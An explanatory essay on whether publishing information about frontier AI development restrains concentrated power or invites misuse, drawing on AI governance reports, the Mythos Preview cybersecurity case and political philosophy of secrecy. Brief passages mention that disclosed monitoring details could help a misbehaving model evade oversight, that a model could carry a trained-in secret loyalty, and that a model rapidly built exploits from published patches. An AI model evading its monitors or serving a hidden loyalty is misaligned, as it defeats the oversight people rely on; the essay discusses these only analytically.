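# Does public information about AI development check concentrated power or enable misuse?

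## What can be made public about AI, and to whom

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) know things about it that nobody else does, such as what the newest model can do, how it behaved in tests, and who inside the company can use it. Writers on technology have argued since at least 2015 over how much of this the companies should publish. Some think secrecy helps a small group acquire concentrated power, meaning the ability to decide matters for many others who cannot resist, correct or replace that group. They also worry about collusion, in which companies or officials who should compete with or check one another instead coordinate at the expense of outsiders. Their opponents think openness about a powerful technology invites misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI, or of knowledge about it, to cause serious harm. Much of the disagreement depends on which information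 is at issue and who gets it.

Modern AI models acquire their behaviour through training rather than having engineers write it out by hand. OpenAI's founding announcement (2015) described researchers designing architectures that "twist themselves into a wide range of algorithms" depending on the data. During training, a program shows the model a vast amount of text or images, or sets it tasks and scores the results, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to gradually improve its performance. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, which allows the developer to watch for abuse and cut people off.

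A developer can also use a model inside the company, often before a public release or without one. This is usually called internal deployment. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer to define it by task. They count any model that does privileged work such as AI research, testing other models or generating training data, even if the public can buy the same model, because a narrower definition would miss much of the work that matters for safety. In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that people there were debating whether to keep future ones in-house permanently. If they do, outsiders will not be able to learn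 about those models by trying them, which is the most basic form of disclosure.

### Kinds of information, kinds of recipient

What a company could disclose about a model falls into roughly seven kinds:

- that the model exists, and what it can do
- test results, and incidents in which the model did something it should not have
- the goals that training pushes it towards
- who decides how to train, use and release it, and by what rules
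- algorithms, the methods behind the training (the unpublished ones that make training cheaper or models more capable are algorithmic secrets)
- the weights
- dangerous discoveries that people make with the model, such as a weakness in software that banks rely on

Bostrom's (2016) *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* divides the subject differently, into openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. The seven items listed here differ greatly in what a stranger could do with them. An account of who signs off on a release helps nobody build a model, whereas releasing the weights hands over the model itself. The items in between are harder to judge. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can describe how it shapes a model's behaviour without exposing much, but that a description of its monitoring could show an intruder, or a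 misbehaving model, how to evade it. Even a routine figure can have side effects. If a company reveals that it has shifted a large share of its computing power to internal use, outsiders learn that AI is taking over its research, and competitors may speed up their own.

The effects of disclosure also depend on who receives the information. Publishing it to everyone reaches the voters, journalists and courts who might act on it, but also attackers. Sharing it with a smaller audience avoids that problem but creates others. Outside researchers can study a model in ways its maker has not thought of, if they get enough access. Rival companies may need to hear about a flaw that their own models share, but regular private talks also give them an opportunity to collude. Governments can compel a company to change course, but they are also among the institutions whose power people fear.

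Auditing is the most commonly proposed compromise. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone cannot establish trust, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose that auditors examine model internals, governance records and the allocation of computing power, interview staff, and publish their conclusions without the secrets, as accountants do with a company's books. At the highest of their four levels of assurance, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now the public would have to rely on auditors who still take some of the company's claims on trust.

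For flaws, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that general facts about risk can go to everyone, while details of a specific vulnerability should go first to those able to fix it. Few companies had committed to anything that definite by the end of that year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on how firmly they committed to sharing named information with named peers or government bodies. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 got 90%, OpenAI got 10%, and seven of the 12 got 25% or less. These scores measure only promises, and a company may share more or less than it promises. A 2026 proposal called total research transparency is at the most open end of the range. It would make nearly all research on the most advanced AI public while keeping the weights secure. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would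 be nice* that everyone could then see more or less whatever any AI researcher can see.

### How the dispute began

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, told an interviewer that they wanted AI in many hands, and Altman thought that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. Within a week the blogger Scott Alexander replied, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), that open release would let "the most careless person in the world" set the pace of research. Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival lab DeepMind, sent Musk the essay on 2 January 2016. The emails appear in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), part of a newsletter that reprints court documents. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that it would make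 sense to become less open as the technology came closer, and that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) later quoted the exchange against Musk, who was suing the company for abandoning its mission. Three weeks after the public promise of openness, two of the founders had agreed in private that it was temporary. People relying on the promise would have wanted to know who was making that decision and how.

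In March 2016 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard answered Alexander with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2016), which called for public knowledge of what AI is for and how it works, including open source code. That August Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that complete secrecy and complete openness both looked "really bad" and sought a compromise. Companies could be open about strategic matters, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards, but selective about technical ones. For example, they might publish the code that defines a system's objective and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it. Most later proposals have been similar compromises.

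### Two causal chains

Hibbard reasons that disclosure lets outsiders detect an abuse, that detection leads to public pressure or legal action, and that this pressure restrains the company or deters it from starting. The model for this is the Volkswagen scandal, in which trade secrecy allowed the carmaker to misrepresent what its emissions software did until owners found out and were furious. Hibbard most fears conversational AI that works paid persuasion into its answers until its operators can steer a whole society. This would be harder to notice than a coup, but people can resist it if disclosure lets them see it.

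Detection does not always lead to pressure. A company loses little by publishing something damning if no law covers it and customers depend too heavily on the product to leave. Hibbard writes of governments responding to "overwhelming public opinion", but the petition was meant to create that opinion, and nobody could be sure it would. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls disclosure that has no effect "transparency washing", and recommends deciding in advance how to analyse what companies disclose and which decisions will depend on it. Detection can also fail, since a company's report may be false. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can hardly verify a report without access to the models, though they think companies have little incentive to lie in a document that a regulator can later hold against them. They add that a company that must publish whatever it finds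 may decide not to look very hard.

The argument against disclosure is that it puts a capability in more hands, and somebody uses it to attack. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay is the usual reference for this, although deliberate attackers hardly figure in it. In the essay, Dr. Good works out how to build a superhuman AI, holds off in order to test it, and publishes the work so far. Dr. Amoral, who is impatient rather than malicious, downloads the plans and switches the machine on. Alexander fears an AI that nobody controls, and he is less worried about Dr. Evil, because a person would at least be in control. His argument also relies on AI advancing very quickly from modest to superhuman ability. He grants that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness does guard against one owner gathering too much power.

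When the reader is malicious rather than careless, the doubtful link is the first, from disclosure to capability, because published information may give attackers nothing they lacked. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a tool or piece of information than without it, and marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and published knowledge already allow. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported in 2024 that they had found very little evidence of open language models helping bad actors more than closed models or ordinary tools did. They made an exception for image generators, which people were already using to make fake nude pictures of real women. Their finding applied to the language models of that time, which were weak by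 the standards of 2026. Hibbard instead expected the chain to fail because only a few institutions would have the computing power that human-level AI would need at first, and governments would notice anyone else trying to build it.

Hibbard also asked how anyone knows that Dr. Good is good. Ben Goertzel, who had written the call for transparency with Hibbard and others, took this further in *Transparent AGI* (2016), on The Multiverse According to Ben. Goertzel admits that any given system might be safer with a well-chosen group, but argues that a closed group with narrow commercial or military aims can do damage even without malice. Goertzel also suspects that such a group would build a worse system than a large and varied community. On this view, the case for secrecy depends mainly on whether advanced AI will come from one neat trick, which a trustworthy group might reasonably keep to itself,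 or from years of accumulated work, which will leak anyway.

### A model that finds software flaws

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company would not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair that software first.

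The news that such a model existed was worth telling everyone. People who run hospitals and power grids learned that they would soon have to patch faster. Attackers learned that such a model was possible, but not how to build one. Rivals learned the same, and perhaps tried harder. Secrecy would not have gained much time anyway, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

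Test results are nearly as safe to publish, but harder to believe. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while the new model did so 181 times. That number can help a government decide how urgently to act, and attackers can't do anything with it. But more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so the team withheld the details and acknowledged that this made some claims difficult to verify. Instead, they published hashes, which are short strings computed from documents that don't reveal their contents. Once a document is released, anyone can recompute its hash to confirm that the text hasn't been altered. This proves that Anthropic had the documents in April, but not that the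 flaws described in them were serious. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, criticizes the model's 244-page technical document for not including a list of the flaws, a count of them or a false alarm rate. An auditor could have addressed this criticism by examining the unrepaired flaws in confidence and publishing a verdict.

Publishing a model's training goals gives the public a stated standard to compare its conduct with, but some capabilities and dispositions would not appear in those goals. Carlini and colleagues say that nobody specifically trained the model to break into software, and that the skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning. Someone who had read the objective, as Krakovna proposed, would not have foreseen it. Published goals also would not expose a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition trained into a model to serve a particular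 person or group, because whoever planted it would leave it out.

Publishing the training algorithms would mostly help rival developers, since few criminals have the computers to train such a model. Some of those rivals, though, belong to hostile states or might release a copy without safeguards. Publishing the weights would let far more people run the model and remove its restrictions, and Anthropic could not recall it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who generally favour open models, concede that a developer cannot fix a model that other people already have. Auditors and outside researchers can examine the weights on the company's machines without taking a copy.

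The maintainer of the software should hear about a flaw first, and users then need time to install the repair. But the repair also discloses the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old version with the new and work out what was wrong. This used to take specialists weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave Mythos Preview 18 published Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them, the first in just under an hour. At that speed an attacker would have been ready 18 days before the repaired browser reached users. The tests covered only one component of Firefox, and a real attacker must still find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. Even so, the speed at which people install updates can determine the offence-defence balance here, meaning whether a piece of knowledge helps attackers more than defenders.

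Some security flaws have no single maintainer to notify. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, and they are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery. Everyone needs to move to newer standards, so the companies had to tell the public something, but they disclosed too little for most people to judge how worried to be. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Publishing the methods would have helped attackers, but withholding them leaves two companies and one government with knowledge of other people's defences that no outsider can check.

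Anthropic chose about 50 organisations to have Mythos Preview first and about 150 more in June, so a private company decided which banks, utilities and countries could repair their software early. Its selection criteria are safe to publish and of interest to everyone, but a list of the critical systems still waiting for access would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues likewise want developers to disclose roughly how many employees can use internal models, and how senior they are, so that outsiders can see how concentrated control is.

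Governments make such decisions too. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company, seeing no other way to comply, disabled both for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specifics of the security concern. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that other models on the market could do the same things without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. The order implied that the problem was more serious than the company claimed, but customers had no evidence from the government to help them judge which was right.

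## Why secret power is hard to justify

When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June, the company's customers lost access to two models for reasons they could not examine. The government may have been right, but philosophers have long argued that people in power owe those they affect an explanation of their actions, and that power which works only in secret is unjust. They were mostly thinking of governments, and their arguments are about the use of power, not about whether individuals may keep their own lives private.

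### Three arguments for publicity

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant suggested testing a policy by imagining that its author announces the maxim behind it, meaning the general rule on which the author is acting. Actions that affect other people's rights are wrong, Kant wrote, if their maxim is "incompatible with publicity". The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If announcing a maxim would defeat its purpose, that is because everyone would oppose it.
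2. Opposition that universal and that predictable can only come from the injustice with which the maxim threatens everyone.
3. So a maxim that can succeed only in secret is unjust.

This is the source of the publicity principle, the claim that a policy is unjust if it could succeed only while the people it affects do not know about it. Kant's examples are mostly about states. A government that signs treaties while reserving the right to break them in an emergency cannot say so, because nobody would sign. A large state that plans to annex a small neighbour must also hide its intention, or the small states will unite against it. Kant thought the test also condemned rebellion, since rebels must hide their plans, whereas a ruler with overwhelming power can announce in advance that he will execute them.

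The ruler in that last example passes the test because he is strong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out, this reasoning lets a despot pass with more and more maxims as his power grows. Kant did say that passing the test does not prove a maxim just. Still, this weakness matters for concentrated power, because the test is much better at ruling out the plans of people plotting to take power than the plans of people who already have it.

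The result of Kant's test also depends on how the maxim is worded. If the police announce that they will raid a mafia house at dawn on Tuesday, they will find it empty, but they can announce a general rule that they may raid suspects without warning and still carry out raids. Kant did not say how general the maxim should be, and almost any maxim passes if it is worded generally enough. The legal philosopher David Luban has suggested that a maxim's failure in public should count against it only if the people who would frustrate it have, at least in part, a morally good reason for doing so. Small states meet this condition because they are entitled to defend themselves, whereas gangsters are not entitled to a warning. The revised test relies on a prior judgement about who may resist, so it cannot settle a dispute on its own, though it does require anyone keeping a secret to say who it is being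 kept from.

OpenAI's 2015 announcement didn't say that its openness was temporary, and the founders' silence about this is hard to justify. If they had disclosed it, some of the researchers who joined for the openness would presumably have gone elsewhere, and they would have had a fair reason to.

Jeremy Bentham, the English reformer who founded modern utilitarianism (the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness), wanted publicity in fact and not just in imagination. Bentham, in *On Publicity*, called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" and unfit to be the system of a regular government. The argument has a factual premise where Kant's has a moral one:

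1. Officials look after their own interests, like everybody else, and will do so at the public's expense if they can.
2. The prospect of exposure, criticism and dismissal restrains them.
3. The public can only criticise or dismiss officials for what it knows about.
4. So government should be open, except where openness would do more harm than good.

Tyler's *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy* describes the imaginary court at the centre of Bentham's scheme, the "Public Opinion Tribunal". It consisted of anyone in the world who took an interest in what officials did, including women and foreigners, who had no vote. Publicity was its only weapon, so Bentham wanted the constitution to require officials to produce the information it needed. He made an exception for national security, but insisted on independent scrutiny to stop officials using security laws to silence their critics.

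Bentham also thought elections should generally be secret, because an open vote exposes the voter to pressure from powerful people. *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth* finds the same concern in his wish to protect critics of the government from retribution. He seems to have wanted people who hold power to act openly, while allowing secrecy to those who might suffer for opposing them.

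The second premise could be false. The political scientist Daniel Naurin studied industry lobbyists in the European Union and found that they appealed to self-interest more in public than behind closed doors, the opposite of what Bentham would predict. James Madison thought secrecy had helped the convention that drafted the US constitution in 1787, because delegates could change their minds without embarrassment. The 1787 debates were secret, but the finished constitution was published. According to a review from the Independent Institute, Brian Kogelmann's book *Secret Government* (2021) argues that less publicity would, in many cases, make politics healthier. These are decent arguments for letting people deliberate in private, but they give much less support to hiding the decision as well.

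John Rawls, the American philosopher of liberalism, built publicity into the idea of justice. In a just society as Rawls describes it, everyone knows the principles that govern the main institutions, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. People can also tell what the principles require and whether others are broadly complying. Rawls's defenders give several reasons for this, of which the most relevant here concerns political autonomy:

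1. People have a weighty interest in being able to understand and endorse the constraints they live under.
2. They cannot do that if the real principles are hidden, or if nobody can tell whether institutions follow them.
3. So we should prefer principles of justice that everyone can know and check.

Suppose courts aim to keep the peace but let people believe they aim at justice, because people accept verdicts more readily that way. A utilitarian might approve if this worked, but Rawls could not, even if nobody ever found out. His publicity requirement still allows many ordinary secrets, because it applies to principles and not to every file. For example, a state can keep the location of its weapons secret if the rule allowing it to do so is public.

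G. A. Cohen objected that Rawls asks for too much precision. During the Second World War, people in Britain were obliged to "do their bit". The obligation was fair, and good-faith effort was enough to meet it, even though nobody could have said exactly how much was required or checked who had done it. One reply is that good faith is enough when an arrangement's burden on people is small compared with what it achieves, and that as the relative burden grows, they have a stronger claim to know what is required and whether others are complying. An AI company that asks the public to rely on its good faith is asking people to carry a risk of unknown size, so Cohen's example does not help it much.

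### Actions that are right only in secret

Not every moral philosopher accepts that secrecy counts against an action. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that some actions are right only if nobody hears about them. If consequences decide what is right, then it matters whether other people will follow the example. Sidgwick's main example is lying. A particular lie may do more good than harm, but if everyone openly agreed that such lies are fine, the general dislike of lying would weaken and people would tell many harmful lies. On this view, it would be wrong to defend the lie publicly even though telling it was right.

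Sidgwick thought utilitarians should also keep fairly quiet about the view that secrecy can make an action right, and might reasonably hope that most people reject it, though he published the view himself. Philosophers use the term "esoteric morality" for a morality whose real rules are known only to a few.

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected that it divides society into rulers who know the real reasons for what they do and subjects who are given a simpler story. Luban thought even this name was too kind, because Sidgwick also wanted to hide the fact that anything was being hidden, and suggested "conspiratorial utilitarianism" instead. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in a 2010 article, "Secrecy in Consequentialism", arguing that anyone who judges actions by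 their consequences must accept that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. In their view, the disapproval we may feel on hearing of such an action does not show that it was wrong.

Sidgwick's point seems hard to deny for a single act by a private person, if one accepts the premise about consequences. It is much weaker when the person acting secretly has power over others and has decided alone that secrecy is for the best. Luban argues that the wise may be few, and leaders certainly are few, but it does not follow that the leaders are wise. Before letting them overrule everyone else in secret, we would need evidence that the process that selected them tends to pick people with better judgment than average. Hibbard asked for the same evidence about Dr. Good. A consequentialist can therefore accept Sidgwick's point about particular acts and still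 want strict public rules against secret power, because a rule that permits secrecy whenever leaders think it best will also allow mistaken or corrupt leaders to act in secret.

### Who decides what stays secret

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, thought that democracies face a conflict over secrecy that they cannot remove by becoming more democratic. In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), Thompson observed that citizens need to know about policies to hold officials to account, but that some policies they may well want would not work if everyone knew about them. For example, the government has to hide its plan for an undercover police operation for the operation to work, but voters then cannot judge whether it was a good idea.

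*People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* finds two defences of secrecy in Thompson's work. One is that the secrecy is necessary. The other is "second order publicity about first order secrecy", which means that the government may keep a secret if the decision to keep that kind of secret is public. In a 1996 book, Thompson and Amy Gutmann had explained that the government may hide the details of a policy if it discloses the policy and the fact that it is hiding the details. Citizens should be able to judge the policy in advance and review the details afterwards. For instance, a government that wanted secret prisons would have to win public approval for having them, but would not have to say where they were.

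Without such a procedure, necessity looks like a weak justification for secrecy. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska describes how the British government used a veto meant for exceptional cases to withhold the Cabinet minutes on going to war in Iraq. The Information Commissioner, the official responsible for enforcing the disclosure law, remarked that the most significant minutes would by definition always be the exceptional ones. Mokrosinska thinks this happens to any rule that permits secrecy above some threshold of danger, because each unforeseen threat becomes a reason to move the threshold. In her view, necessity never authorises a government to break the principles its authority rests on. At most, the community may later find that it has no reason to regret what the government did. She calls this vindication, a term she takes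 from David Owen, and says the act remains unjustified. Presumably the community has to learn of the act before it can reach that verdict.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar (2007), in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, doubts that Thompson and Gutmann's procedure can work. Someone has to estimate how much harm a disclosure would do, but nobody can do that in public without revealing the secret. The task therefore falls to the executive, the body the public was worried about. Sagar compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. Explaining why a secret is necessary can also reveal part of it, and sometimes even admitting that the secret exists can do so. Officials can then decline to explain, or give reasons too general to assess.

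Giving the secrets to a smaller group of overseers shifts the problem to the overseers. Those from the executive's party may collude with it, and those from the other party may leak or suppress information for political advantage. Overseers also depend on the executive for information. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee, for example, learned about the government's warrantless wiretapping from the news. Bentham proposed opening the files later, since the harm from publicity usually ends, but he conceded that in defence and foreign affairs it may not. Someone in office also has to agree to open them.

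The remaining check is leaks, which do not depend on the good faith of the people in charge. Sagar credits them, rather than any official procedure, with exposing the wiretapping and the secret transfer of detainees. He does not much like this conclusion, because a state cannot legalise leaking without permitting its own staff to disobey, and readers cannot check an anonymous source any better than they can check a minister.

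Sagar argued in a later book, reviewed by Aftergood (2014) in *Secrets and Leaks*, that breaking the law to disclose a secret can be morally justified under five conditions. The leak must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, be as limited as possible, and be made openly, though a leaker may stay anonymous if the wrongdoing is gross. Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, found these rules impractical and too restrictive, and thought Sagar overestimated the damage leaks do.

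Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy, thinks Sagar gave up on official review too early. Between 1996 and 2012, an appeals panel inside the US executive branch fully overturned agencies' classification decisions in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41%. Congress has since forced disclosure of the intelligence budget, which Sagar had used as an example of a secret that nobody could get released. So insiders with different incentives do sometimes correct each other, much more often than Sagar's argument suggests. But a panel can review a decision only if someone appeals it, and people can't appeal the classification of a document they don't know exists.

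### Two secrets about a model

The principles of Kant, Bentham and Rawls become relevant to a company when it holds power over people who cannot opt out, for example because its model can find security holes in software that everybody depends on. A phone maker that keeps next year's phone secret wrongs nobody, because anyone who dislikes the phone can choose not to buy it.

If the company withholds the weights of such a model, it could defend this with a public rule: developers may withhold weights that would help people do serious damage, provided they announce the model and publish what it can do. Announcing the rule does not make the weights easier to steal. Criminals would object to it, but they have no claim to the weights. Voters know what the company is holding back and why, so they can demand an audit or a different rule. This approach meets Thompson and Gutmann's conditions fairly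 well and is roughly how Anthropic handled Mythos Preview in April.

The rule may still be unfair. Withholding the weights also leaves the company in control of the model, and a university or small country that wants to run its own copy may reasonably object, though it at least knows what it is objecting to. Sagar's problem also applies in a milder form, because the company itself judges how dangerous release would be. But paying customers and outside testers can use a model without having its weights and judge for themselves what it can do, while citizens have no comparable way to test a claim about a classified file.

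Now suppose that the company hides the model's existence. If it does so because it fears that legislators or the public would step in, its plan works only because people with good reason to interfere do not know that they should, and it fails Kant's test even with Luban's repair. Hiding the model from spies, or from rivals who might speed up their own work in response, is easier to defend. A public rule could allow developers to keep a model unannounced while they secure it. US agencies already use something similar, the "Glomar response", in which they refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a rule allowing such responses can survive publicity, as long as the public debates the permitted grounds and there are procedural checks. A company that says it sometimes has models it does not talk about could perhaps defend itself in the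 same way, but a company that denies having any could not, because it would be hiding the secrecy as well as the model, as Sidgwick recommended.

Even the honest version has difficulty meeting the rest of Thompson and Gutmann's conditions. People would know only that some company might have some model. They could not ask for a review of it or find out who was using it and for what. By the time they heard of it, the company might have used it to do irreversible things. The company would also decide when the model was secure enough to announce. A deadline for the announcement would help, as would a duty to tell some outside body at once, although that body would then be in the position of Sagar's overseers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has called training the most advanced AI in secret both unsafe and unethical.

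Without such rules, the public depends on people willing to talk, such as the sources for November's report on unreleased models. Sagar's conditions require a leak to reveal an abuse of public authority. They do not fit AI whistleblowers very well, because an AI company can have great power over the public without holding any public authority.

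## Privacy and majority rule in a society without secrets

Leaks may become routine whatever philosophers conclude about when leaking is right. Samuel Shadrach, who writes about surveillance and technology, argued in 2025 that secrets are becoming impossible to keep. He thinks this is mostly good news, because ordinary people will be able to control the organisations that govern them. He accepts that weapon designs would leak too, because he assumes a well-informed majority could still stop anyone who tried to use them.

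### Shadrach's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Cheap computing has made hacking and spying cheap, so that even individuals can now steal secrets from states. Each theft adds to the number of parties who hold a piece of information, and that number never falls. Shadrach (2025), in *One pager*, guesses that once about 50 parties have it, it is all but certain to become public.
2. Everyone will therefore learn what powerful organisations want and how they make decisions.
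3. If most people dislike what they learn, they can coordinate to shut an organisation down or build another to replace it.
4. The same leaks will reveal how to make whatever those organisations can make, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and advanced AI.
5. This is tolerable, because people will also be able to see any small group that tries to build such a weapon, and a majority can stop it.

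The claim about leaks is plausible as a trend, but some widely shared secrets have lasted. Thousands of people worked on British codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and the public heard almost nothing about it until the 1970s. Shadrach could answer that these workers were all on the same side, and that nobody could carry off their files on a memory stick. But a group planning to seize power only needs to keep its secret until the plan has worked.

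Shadrach's case is fairly strong on nuclear weapons. Only nine governments have them, and he thinks threats from those nine restrain other governments more than lack of knowledge does. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) adds that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. *Open-Source Nukes* (2025), a law article, goes further and argues that secrecy increases the danger by making hidden laboratories more likely.

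Shadrach extends the reasoning to biological weapons. He says most of them still need factories that governments can watch. He would prefer a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI, and to bioweapons research before small groups can make the weapons. If small groups do become able to make them, he weakly prefers a world where everyone has the knowledge and can see who is using it to one where a few secretive organisations have it.

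### Can a majority stop a small group?

Shadrach worries that total surveillance would help dictatorships last much longer. He expects something nearer to 99% surveillance, from phones, drones and satellites, which especially motivated people such as political dissidents could still avoid with some difficulty. But someone building a biological weapon is presumably at least as motivated as a dissident, and so could avoid it too. Surveillance complete enough to catch the weapon-maker would also catch dissidents, which would give whoever runs it the tool that Shadrach fears.

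Detection would be hard, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one person in a million is trying to cause mass death, or about 8,000 people worldwide. A system that catches 99% of them misses 80. If it also wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, the police have eight million innocent suspects to clear, and the people they most need to find have taken the most care to look ordinary.

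A majority is also slow to act, because people have to notice a threat, agree that it is one, and get the authorities to respond. They can save time by agreeing on rules in advance and leaving enforcement to the police, but some attacks would still happen too fast for the police to stop, as Claude Mythos Preview's quick work on the Firefox repairs suggests. A group may also work in a country whose government tolerates it, and a majority living elsewhere can do little about that short of sanctions or war.

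The larger difficulty is that members of a dissolved organisation still know what they learned there. By Shadrach's own reasoning, the number of people who know a dangerous recipe only goes up. Until a good defence existed, the majority would have to stop every new group that acquired the recipe, because attackers would need to succeed only once. With a contagious disease, even detecting every release on the day it happened might be too late, since making and distributing a vaccine takes months.

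So the assumption holds reasonably well for weapons that need a large factory and a long time to build, but badly for anything a few people can make quietly. For powerful organisations, it holds only for a limited time. People can close down a company that still depends on its customers and staff, but once a group has concentrated power, they can know everything about it and still be unable to act.

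### Watching the watchers

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, had made a more careful case for openness in *The Transparent Society*, a book from the late 1990s. In its first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, he imagines two cities where cameras on every lamp post have almost ended street crime. In one city, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, anyone can look through any camera, including those at police headquarters. An officer there arresting a teenage shoplifter is careful about the suspect's rights because she knows that anyone may be watching.

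This is reciprocal transparency, in which people can watch their watchers as well as their watchers can watch them. It is less drastic than the world Shadrach expects, because Brin's second city bans cameras from some indoor places and treats homes as "sacrosanct". Brin left out a third city without cameras because he thought the rich and the authorities would have them even if they were illegal, and that a ban would mainly stop everyone else from looking back.

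The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) replied in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* that equal access does not bring equal benefits. He gives the example of a police officer who stops you and asks for identification. With your name, the officer can search databases, open a record on you or put you on a watch list. You can ask for the officer's name in return, but you can't do much with it.

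Schneier suggests treating existing power as an exponent on the value of new information. If a citizen has a power of 1 and a police force has a power of 3, two units of information are worth 2 to the citizen and 8 to the police. If each side learns two more units about the other, the values become 4 and 64. Both have gained, but the advantage of the police has grown from fourfold to sixteenfold. If power were a multiplier instead, the advantage would have stayed at threefold. Nobody has measured such an exponent, so the formula illustrates Schneier's claim but doesn't prove it. Boing Boing (2008) added that the public can't be sure the powerful are disclosing everything. It turned out that Britain's tax authority had been running a high-security filing system for the very rich.

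Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, answers that powerful people also get more out of secrets than weak people do, so a society full of secrets suits them best. His remedy is to set elites against each other, such as regulators against moguls and unions against management, and to let citizens pool their power in campaigning organisations. He also thinks that if only the powerful lost their privacy, elites would control the definition of "powerful" and exploit every exception.

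Schneier's own best example fits Brin's remedy quite well. In 2005 the New York police arrested Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old, over a shooting that he had committed. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. He said the detective had tried to talk him out of getting a lawyer, and the detective denied under oath having questioned him at all. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors cut their offer from 15 years to seven, and the detective was charged with perjury. The recording helped Crespo against a more powerful detective because prosecutors were willing to act on it. If the detective's friends had controlled the prosecutor's office, it might have done Crespo no good.

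It is harder to say how often that happens. Brin claims that judges throw out the arrest every time the police charge someone for recording them, but his evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Schneier, in *Power and the Internet* (2013), observes that online movements have blocked particular actions by the powerful, but that "the unorganized go back to being unorganized" while governments and companies continue their efforts. Reciprocal transparency probably restrains officials where courts, newspapers and opposition parties are independent of them. Elsewhere, ordinary people give up their privacy and get very little in return.

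### What a majority may do to people who disagree

Brin and Schneier worry mainly about governments, companies and the rich. In the future Shadrach describes, the majority would have great power too, and he is unsure who would define crime. "Which morality becomes the majority morality?" he asks. He thinks each nuclear-armed country might impose a single moral outlook on itself and its dependents, with liberalism and religions as the leading candidates. He compares the change to leaving a city for a small town, where everybody knows your business.

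Shadrach argues that truth will do well in a transparent society if people can defend themselves for long enough to persuade others. He says nuclear weapons make this possible for countries, and guns make it possible for individuals where the law tolerates them. But guns would do little to protect a dissenter whose neighbours are also armed and far more numerous.

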